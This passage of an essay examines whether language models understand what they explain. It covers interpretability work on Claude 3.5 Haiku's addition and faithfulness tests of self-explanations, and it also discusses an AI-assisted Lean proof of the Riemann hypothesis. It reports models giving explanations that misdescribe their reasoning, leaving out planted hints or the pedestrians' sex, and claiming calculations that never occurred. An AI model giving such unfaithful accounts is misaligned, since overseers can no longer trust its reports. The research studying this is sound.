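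These comparisons are less direct than the one on SimpleToM, which asks matched questions about the same story. On OpenToM, for example, the researchers compared questions about attitudes with questions about beliefs, and one kind might simply be harder than the other. The three models are also far weaker than the leading ones. Recognising what a shopper knows is easier than explaining it, so the study is only indirect evidence about models that can explain a concept.

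### How much depends on the model and the task

Changing the model or the prompt can greatly change the gap. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini on problems about a market where competing sellers choose their positions. It used five versions of the instructions, with 27 judgments for each. GPT-4.1-mini stated the relevant knowledge correctly in 19% to 33% of cases, depending on the version, but acted correctly in only one of the 135 cases.

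Even if a model states the right thing as often as it acts correctly, it may not be acting on what it says. With one version of the instructions, GPT-5-mini did each in 7 of its 27 cases, and the researchers concluded that the gap had closed. But their detailed results suggest that in 4 of the 27 cases the model made a correct statement and then acted wrongly. If so, it must also have acted correctly in 4 cases without making the correct statement.

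A model sometimes fails to apply a rule even when the prompt states it. In an experiment in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B had to say whether all the numbers in a list were positive. The researchers told it to start by assuming they were, read the list from left to right, and change its answer if it found a number that was not. These instructions helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists got longer.

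It would be odd to say that the model did not understand the word "all", since a tired clerk can understand the question and still miss one negative number in a long column. Errors that become more common as a task gets longer look more like such lapses. An error on a short, simple case, such as choosing a word that doesn't rhyme when asked for one that does, is better evidence of misunderstanding. An average failure rate combines both kinds of error.

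Researchers have found that some small open models and some leading models of early 2026 state a rule correctly and then misapply it, so a correct explanation does not guarantee correct application. The size of the gap varies too much to give a typical figure. In the potemkin experiment, DeepSeek-R1 had a potemkin rate of 0.18 when it classified examples from game theory and 0.82 when it classified psychological biases. In tasks with compilers and coloured grids, models often acted correctly but could not correctly say why or state the full rule. A rate measured for one model on one kind of task is a poor guide to other models or tasks.

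The student argument works only if models apply the concepts they explain about as reliably as students who explain them equally well. Neither the potemkin experiment nor its closest successor tested people on the same tasks.

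## Does a model's explanation report how it reached its answer?

Examiners can test a model's explanation of a subject by asking the model to apply it. A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is harder to test, because the examiner has to know what actually produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found what produced a model's answer to a small addition problem.

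### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Each neuron in a language model usually does several unrelated jobs, which makes neurons hard to interpret. So the researchers trained a substitute network whose 30 million parts, called features, often stand for one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

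For 36 + 59 they found two paths that work at the same time:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path fixes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model answers 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. Neither path carries a one. The estimate replaces the carrying step taught at school, since the last digit alone would fit both 85 and 95.

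The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The researchers traced the sum in this conversation too and found the same features, so being asked about the sum had not made the model switch to the school method.

The tracing method could have missed a carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gives them a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of what the model does. In experiments on other models, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found signs that carries have a separate mechanism from the ones that produce each digit. But the last-digit path in Haiku does affect its answers. The same features were active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where it had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year.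 When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Right about addition, wrong about itself

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in two different ways. It learned to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, and people who explain a sum like this one usually mention carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the right number became likely, without specifying a method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says only that this may be why Haiku's explanation doesn't match its method. This is plausible, because the people who wrote the training text add differently from Haiku, so it could hardly have learned to describe its own method by imitating them.

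The reply about carrying correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, and a teacher would accept it. It is mostly false as a description of how the model reached its answer, although the model did combine the 6 and the 9.

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) points out that when a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again, and nothing guarantees that the second run describes the first. This is a good reason not to assume that a self-explanation is faithful, but it doesn't justify the paper's title. The second run uses the same weights, and the model can pass on information that it computed while reading the question. Experiments are needed to determine whether it uses that information in its explanation.

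A chain of thought is more likely to show how the model reached its answer, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested a small open model, Olmo-3-7B, as it added numbers step by step in writing. The study blocked the model from attending to particular pieces of its working and measured how much its later predictions changed. After the final stage of training, blocking a piece about carrying changed them more than blocking a random piece. So when this model writes that it carries a one, the written 1 probably helps to produce the answer.

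Models do not always use the steps they write, though. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, they found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

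### Influences that explanations leave out

Researchers doubted models' self-explanations before they could trace features inside a model. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a Microsoft study of an early version of GPT-4, distinguished explanations that fit a model's output from explanations that fit the process behind it. Haiku's explanation about carrying fits only the output.

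In the same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations would mention a planted influence on their answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they showed models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models then leaned towards the first option in new questions, but their explanations didn't mention this influence. In later experiments, researchers planted hints about the answer, and models that used the hints mentioned doing so in only a minority of their chains of thought.

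This kind of test works only if the planted influence changes the model's answer. That happens less often with newer models, and when a model ignores a hint, its explanation does not need to mention it. Researchers therefore needed a test that would still work on better models.

### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model says a patient probably has no heart disease and gives his age as the reason. If age was the reason, an observer has grounds to expect a different answer about a similar patient thirty years older.

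The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second case from the same dataset that differs from the first in at most two details.
3. Five other models predict what the first model will answer in the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
4. The first model answers the second case, and the researchers count the correct predictions.

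They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases, with 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered subjects such as heart disease, income, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups of people.

To score the explanations, they calculated the normalised simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement in prediction that the explanations deliver:

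NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictors are right about 80 of 100 cases without the explanations and 86 with them. The gain is (0.86 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.30, so the explanations reduced errors by 30%. A gain of 1 would mean that the predictors made no errors with the explanations, 0 that their accuracy did not change, and a negative gain that the explanations lowered it. The gain measures only the net change, so the explanations might have corrected nine predictions and spoiled three.

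All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%, so for the highest-scoring models the explanations removed about a third of the errors. The average score was much higher for diabetes (42.8%) than for the moral dilemmas (6.0%).

A model may give different answers to the same question, so nobody can predict its answers perfectly. Mayne and colleagues therefore also estimated the highest score that each of two models could have reached. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, whose explanations scored 34.9%. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score was not due to randomness.

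### The swapped pedestrians

Some explanations made the predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors get the second case wrong after reading the explanation. This happened 5.8% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. For most of the large models, the rate was about 7%.

In one of the dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the groups, so that going straight would kill the four women. Following that principle would again mean going straight, but GPT-5.2 now chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair.

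The sex of the pedestrians seems to have affected the choice, but the explanation left it out. A single pair can't prove that sex had an effect, since a model might choose more or less at random when the numbers are equal. But the pair does show how badly a clear and sensible explanation can mislead someone who relies on it.

Most misleading explanations do not look like attempts to hide a prejudice. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were misleading more often if the two people differed in education or occupation, but no more often than usual if they differed in race, sex or age. Education and occupation are obvious things to mention, so the explanations may simply have failed to reflect how much weight the models gave them.

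### Whether the predictors read the explanations

The test relies on language models as observers, and they may not use the explanations they read. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of simpler programs that sort texts into classes, for example biographies by profession. They chose the texts so that always giving the correct class would match the program only half the time. On several datasets, language models that saw no explanations or examples matched it more than 70% of the time. They had apparently solved the sorting task themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the program.

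Explanations added little to this, and their quality hardly seemed to matter. One method explained the class "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with words like "scholarship" and "professor", but the predictors averaged 71.2% on these biographies with either.

This is less damaging to Mayne and colleagues' findings than it sounds, because a predictor that ignores explanations does equally well with and without them, so its gain is zero. The shortcut can therefore hide the value of an explanation, but it can't produce a positive gain. Poché and colleagues also used fairly small predictors that did not reason before answering, and none of the explanations came from the program whose outputs were being predicted.

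More worryingly, when they replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 1" to block the shortcut, the best explanations were fake ones that only revealed which class each label stood for. An explanation can thus help a predictor without describing how the program decides. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, for example, the predictors might have inferred from a hesitant explanation that the model would easily change its answer, even if the reasons in the explanation were wrong.

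### Same answers, different process

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations at all. Many of these tests remove or change the words that an explanation calls important and check whether the answer changes. The researchers say that such tests make three assumptions, none of which holds for language models:

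- Two models give the same answers only if they reason in the same way. But even a single model can give different answers, and different explanations, when someone repeats the question.
- A model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning about them is similar. But removing a comma can change a model's answer.
- Each part of the input makes its own separate contribution to the answer. But a model may go on calling a review positive after someone has deleted every word that expressed an opinion.

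They do not discuss prediction-based tests separately, because they think those tests rest on the same ideas. The experiment by Mayne and colleagues avoids some of these problems by using real cases instead of damaged sentences, letting two details change together, and estimating how much of the error is due to randomness.

The sum 36 + 59 shows why the first assumption is still a problem. Someone who believes that Haiku carries the one will expect it to answer 96 to 37 + 59, and it probably will. The prediction would then be correct even though the self-explanation is false. Observers could make the same prediction without any explanation, so their accuracy would be 1 with or without one, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

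A good score therefore shows that a model's explanations give some accurate information about which details its answers depend on, but not that they describe the steps by which the model computes those answers. A patient may only want to know which details mattered, such as whether the answer would have been different if she had been younger. An engineer who wants to know whether the model will go wrong on unusual inputs may also need to know the steps.

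### What models know about themselves

An explanation might help observers because it is a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. The table shows the NSG for the three best models in each family.

| Family | With the model's own explanations | With another model's explanations | Advantage in percentage points |
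|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations helped predictors more than outsiders' explanations did in every model family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But they are small, as outsiders' explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of what the predictors learned could therefore have come from any capable model that knew the answer.

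Some of the advantage may come from the chain of thought, which a model can use when it explains itself but an outsider can't. The Gemma 3 models, which do not reason in writing before they answer, had the smallest advantage, but they still had one.

Experiments in *Looking Inward* (2024) also suggest that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. A model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model struggled when the behaviour was long, such as writing a story. But *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 study in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

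Knowing what one tends to do is also different from observing how one does it. People may know that they always order the fish without knowing how they decide. To test for something closer to observation, Anthropic researchers added the internal pattern for a concept to a Claude model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything, which it sometimes did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ran a similar experiment on four open models and added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported tampering in these trials too, even though the instructions told them to distinguish tampering from the effect of the prompt. They may have noticed something odd without being able to tell where it came from. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model from the original experiment, which might have done better.

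*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, concludes that such privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right. These experiments don't justify accepting any particular self-explanation without checking it.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

If models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, developers might get better self-explanations by rewarding faithful ones. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small open models in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. One of their examples is a question about why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the researchers insert the word "secretly" and the model then answers that Jordan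 wanted to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention the word. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

The researchers rewarded the models for following this rule. They scored the models by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether it appeared in the explanation, with 1 being perfect. The scores rose from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66, depending on the model and on whether the insertion was a random word or a hint such as a teacher's opinion.

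In a separate experiment, the models were trained only to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. They became fairly good at this, but when they explained their answers, they often still wrote that the word had made no difference. So a model can have information about what influenced it and leave it out of its explanation.

The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, one model scored only 0.18 on hints about the answer, and the other showed no transfer to them. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions were influential by testing the models before training. Training changed the models, so part of the gain may have come from their answers shifting to match those labels.

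*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its description of how it handles a type of request matches what it does. Agreement can increase because the descriptions become more accurate or because the behaviour changes to fit them. Either change may suit a developer who wants a predictable model, but only the first improves the model's self-knowledge.

Making explanations look better is easier than making them faithful. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to change a text just enough to reverse their own verdict on it, such as whether a film review was positive. Models told to identify the key evidence first made edits that more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but those edits reversed the models' verdicts less often.

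### What a false self-explanation says about understanding

Haiku gave the right sum and described carrying correctly. Its mistake was about how it had reached the sum, which is no more reason to think that it misunderstands addition than the psychology professor's story about monkeys was to think that he misunderstood pendulums. A false self-explanation is evidence against understanding only if systems that don't understand a subject give more of them than systems that do. Results for weak models hint at this. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models were much better at reversing their own verdicts, and Mayne and colleagues found that the smallest models misled the predictors most often. Among the leading companies' models, however, size and faithfulness showed no clear connection.

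Nor does a faithful self-explanation show understanding, as the child who blamed the car wash for the flat battery showed.

Haiku's false report weakens the inference from a good explanation to competence. The model explains carrying as well as a pupil would, but apparently does something else when it adds without writing out the steps, so its explanation does little to predict whether it can add two ten-digit numbers that way. Its answers to such sums would be better evidence, as would finding a general method inside it, like the addition mechanism that *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes in another model. If Haiku writes out the carrying before it answers, it may well be using the method it explains, and a reader can check each line.

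The dilemma about the pedestrians is harder to interpret because there is no agreed right answer to compare with the model's choice. GPT-5.2 stated a principle and then broke it. It may have misunderstood the principle by failing to recognize that swerving is an active measure, or it may have understood the principle and chosen on other grounds. An examiner could start by asking whether swerving is compatible with the principle. If the model answers that it isn't, the fault is more likely to be in its explanation of why it made that choice.

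## What does a correct explanation establish, whoever produced it?

People who ask a language model why something is true may only want a correct explanation, whether or not the model understands it. They can often check the explanation without knowing anything about its author. For example, we can prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. An odd number is one more than an even number, so we can write any two of them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2 = 2(a + b + 1), which is even. This proof holds whether a mathematician wrote it, a child copied it from a blackboard, or it came about by accident, like the tape in Block's footnote. Of the three conclusions that an explanation might support, only its own correctness does not depend on facts about the author.

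### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, its value is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros limit how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard estimate.

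On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a generalized hypothesis about a family of related functions. He published it only as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems.

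The certificate answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem as mathematicians normally state it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

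Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone who writes this in Lean for "natural numbers" has made a mistake, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean allows the false version to be stated but would reject any proof of it.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written by different programmers accepted the proof. So the theorem is true, and nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude to find this out.

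A human author does not make a proof correct either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another proof of the generalized hypothesis on the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models.

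### When the checked proof is not the one people read

Lean checks only what is written in Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI, many of them with Lean code. In a post for the Xena Project, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with such code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

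The written argument can also differ from the checked one when both reach the same theorem. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The theorem is then certain, but the explanation people read might still contain a mistake.

### Accepting a proof before anyone can follow it

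In *We have proof automation now*, the programmer Adam Langley (2026) writes that, at least in theory, only the existence of a proof matters once the statement being proved is right. He is thinking of software, and someone who wants a guarantee that a program will never corrupt a file has little reason to read the proof.

In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding. Proofs become a less reliable proxy when they can be produced without anyone understanding them. Teachers face the same problem when a student recites a good explanation from memory. Sanderson suggests giving academic credit for good new explanations, as universities have long done for proofs of open problems.

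Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, writes that whoever proves a theorem must at the very least explain what they did and which steps needed new ideas. Alpöge could not yet do this properly. He admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and promised to write it up. A written version existed, but its first theorem began with the trivial observation that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. Alpöge said this version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke, and puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

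In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this one last. He had explained why digestion matters in September, when the Navier–Stokes problem was still open, using that problem as his example. Tao (2026) wrote that a solution would not radically change weather forecasting, for example, because engineers and scientists already simulate fluids well. He feared that a solution produced mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

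People have begun to digest the Riemann proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into three stages:

- A long argument in number theory puts an upper limit on certain sums over the primes.
- A zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would leave a trace in those sums that the limit rules out, so there is no such zero.
- The zeros in question lie symmetrically about the line where the real part is 1/2. Since none lies to the right of the line, none lies to the left.

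Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. The second uses methods that specialists know well, and anyone can follow the third, given the symmetry.

Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims without fully proving any of them. A reader can learn much more from this guide than from 17 million lines of code, but only the code proves the theorem. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

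### What the proof suggests about Claude

When a model explains the seasons, it may only be reworking explanations from its training text. Claude could draw on a great deal of published number theory, but its training text contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one. Claude's proof is therefore much stronger evidence of understanding than a good explanation of the seasons.

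It is hard to say how much stronger. Alpöge chose the approach and guided much of the work, so some of the understanding behind the proof is his, though he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Lean also rejects faulty steps, so a system that often went wrong could keep trying until Lean accepted the result, and the finished proof would show no sign of the failures. A checker can therefore make up for some gaps in an author's understanding of the subject, although blind guessing could never produce an argument this long.

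On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It is hard to shorten an argument that much without knowing which parts matter, so this is a further sign of understanding, but here too people and the model worked together.

### Right answers from wrong derivations

Most answers do not come with a proof that a computer can check, and people often look only at the final result. A pupil simplifying 16/64 might cross out both sixes and get 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid, since crossing out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3.

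In 2025 language models often gave right answers that they could not prove. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov et al., 2025) tested leading models on full proofs of the six problems in that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about a quarter of the marks and every other model less than 5%. Some of these models had done very well in competitions that count only the final number.

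*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck et al., 2025) compared marking only the final answer with marking the proof as well, on the same problems. When the proof also had to be correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by about 8 percentage points, while OpenAI o3's fell by almost 30. A correct answer was therefore much better evidence of a correct proof from Gemini 2.5 Pro than from o3.

Models have since improved a great deal. Later in 2025, a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where markers read full proofs (Beisbart 2026, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*). In 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Models can still give correct answers with faulty derivations, but it is no longer true that models in general produce answers and not proofs.

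In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), theoretical physicists tested newer models on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, gave the right final answer to 49 of them. The researchers marked only the final answers, most of which were numbers that are hard to guess. An agent whose errors cancelled out would have received full credit, but this is much less likely to happen when the answer is a long decimal than when it is 1/4.

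Wrong numbers sometimes showed that an agent had copied a derivation. One problem required agents to adapt a published calculation from five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

At first, the researchers thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the physicists corrected them, Astra's answers turned out to be right. Benny, the boy who added decimals wrongly, also had answers that disagreed with the answer key, and he believed the key was at fault. Asking who had more authority would not have distinguished his case from Astra's, but redoing the calculations would. If Astra and an expert had made the same error, it would have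 been harder to find, because nobody would have had a reason to recheck answers that matched.

### A teacher who does not believe what she teaches

In *Learning from Words*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2008) argues that people can gain knowledge by trusting a speaker who lacks it. Her example is Stella, a teacher and devout creationist who thinks evolutionary theory is false. Stella also thinks that she should teach what the scientific evidence supports, so she studies the subject and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. They believe her. Lackey argues that Stella doesn't know this, because knowing something requires believing it. Her pupils do know it, on Lackey's view, because Stella's statements are reliable.

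The knowledge may come from the biologists whose books Stella read, but the pupils still got it through someone who didn't have it. By the same reasoning, people could gain knowledge from a model that has no beliefs, as long as what it writes is reliable.

Stella lacks belief, but she may understand evolutionary theory better than many people who accept it, and this helps her teach it accurately. A speaker without understanding is more like a receptionist who reads a doctor's note to a patient. The doctor has written that the patient should not take certain tablets with grapefruit, because grapefruit slows the breakdown of the drug. The patient can learn this from a receptionist who has no idea how it works. But if the patient asks whether orange juice is safe, the receptionist can only guess. Listeners therefore have a practical reason to care whether a speaker understands, since they may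 ask something the note does not cover.

Alison Hills, who listed six abilities that come with understanding why something is true, argues that understanding is harder to pass on by testimony than knowledge is. The patient now knows why grapefruit is a problem, but may be unable to work out from this whether a smaller dose would help, and being able to draw such conclusions is part of understanding. The listener has to learn to use the reason the speaker gives. This takes no effort when someone hears that a lamp is off because its plug was pulled out, since they already know what plugs do. If someone proved the Riemann hypothesis, experts might need years to understand the proof.

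If listeners have to do this work themselves, they may be able to do it even when the explanation's author understood nothing. A pupil could learn why two odd numbers add up to an even number by working through the lines about 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, even if those lines had been produced by chance.

### Readers who cannot check

A reader can also test an explanation by trying to get from the reasons to the conclusion, and may notice that a step is missing. But people often ask about subjects they know too little about to do this, and then they have to judge the explanation by how it sounds.

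In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), participants read models' answers to questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. If wrong answers are as likely as right ones to come with long explanations, the likelihood ratio for length is 1, and readers should ignore length when judging whether an answer is correct.

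The researchers also rewrote the explanations to express doubt when the model's own probabilities suggested it was unsure. Participants' confidence then matched the accuracy of the answers more closely. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but that is no reason to think readers have become better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

A reader who can't judge an explanation can still look at the record of whoever gave it. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins but gives no reasons a biologist could follow. Beisbart thinks its past success justifies believing its next prediction, or at least believing that the prediction will be close. A patient could ask how often a model has been right about similar symptoms in cases where doctors later confirmed what was wrong. That record would be better evidence than a long, confident explanation the patient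 can't check.

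## Can a look inside the model settle whether it understands?

A long record of correct answers doesn't show how a model reached them, but researchers can look for evidence of that inside the model. They can copy every number it computes, while nobody can record a student's brain in that much detail. They still have to work out what the numbers represent.

### Reading a representation and altering it

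As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether one layer's activations carry the information that a text is about a bridge. They collect activations for many texts about bridges and many about other things, and train a simple program called a linear probe to tell them apart. The probe learns a list of weights w and a number b, and calculates

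score = w · x + b

from the activations x. That is, it multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and then adds b. A positive score means "about a bridge". If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the activations carry the information.

The model may not use that information, though. A detective might work out a man's route from the mud on his shoes, but the man didn't find his way by the mud. Researchers therefore also alter activations and see whether the answer changes. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes a version with three runs:

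1. In the clean run, the model reads a question normally and gives the correct answer a probability, P(clean).
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the subject of the question and record the activations.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the normal question again, but the researchers replace one of its activations with the corrupted one. The correct answer now has the probability P(patched).

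The effect of that activation is P(clean) − P(patched). If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the effect is 0.6, so the activation mattered. If the probability doesn't fall, the model may not have used that activation, or may have had another way to reach the answer.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have learned that "Austin" tends to follow sentences like this one, and the answer would be the same either way. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model names the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse and may or may not have identified Justin Bieber first.

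The researchers traced Haiku's answer and found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model write something that was not a capital.

The researchers then asked about Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they turned off the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and turned on the California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

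Nothing in the sentence mentions California. If the model had only memorised that "Austin" goes with "Dallas", changing the Texas features should have left the answer alone or spoiled it. "Sacramento" is the expected answer if a later part of the model finds the capital of whatever state it receives. "Austin" was about equally probable under both explanations, so it could not help to choose between them. An ordinary question about Oakland would have helped only a little, because the model could have memorised that answer too, whereas it is much less likely to have memorised an answer for a Dallas in California.

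The trace also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, alongside the two-step route through Texas. When the researchers made the swap, the two-step route determined the model's answer, at least at the strength they used.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a newer method that finds the internal patterns for words a model is ready to say. A Chinese news report, 量子位's *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意识」*, describes some of their experiments. Claude answered 8 when asked how many legs an animal that spins webs has, but it answered 6 when the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. If the model had memorised these four answers separately, they would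 be unlikely to change together, so this is some evidence that it connects facts about a country.

Such swaps don't always produce the right answer. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), researchers changed Denmark to Jamaica inside a model that reads both images and text. The model's answer should have changed from CPH, the code for Copenhagen's airport, to KIN, the code for Kingston's, but it changed to SIN, the code for Singapore's.

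### Concepts and the state of the world

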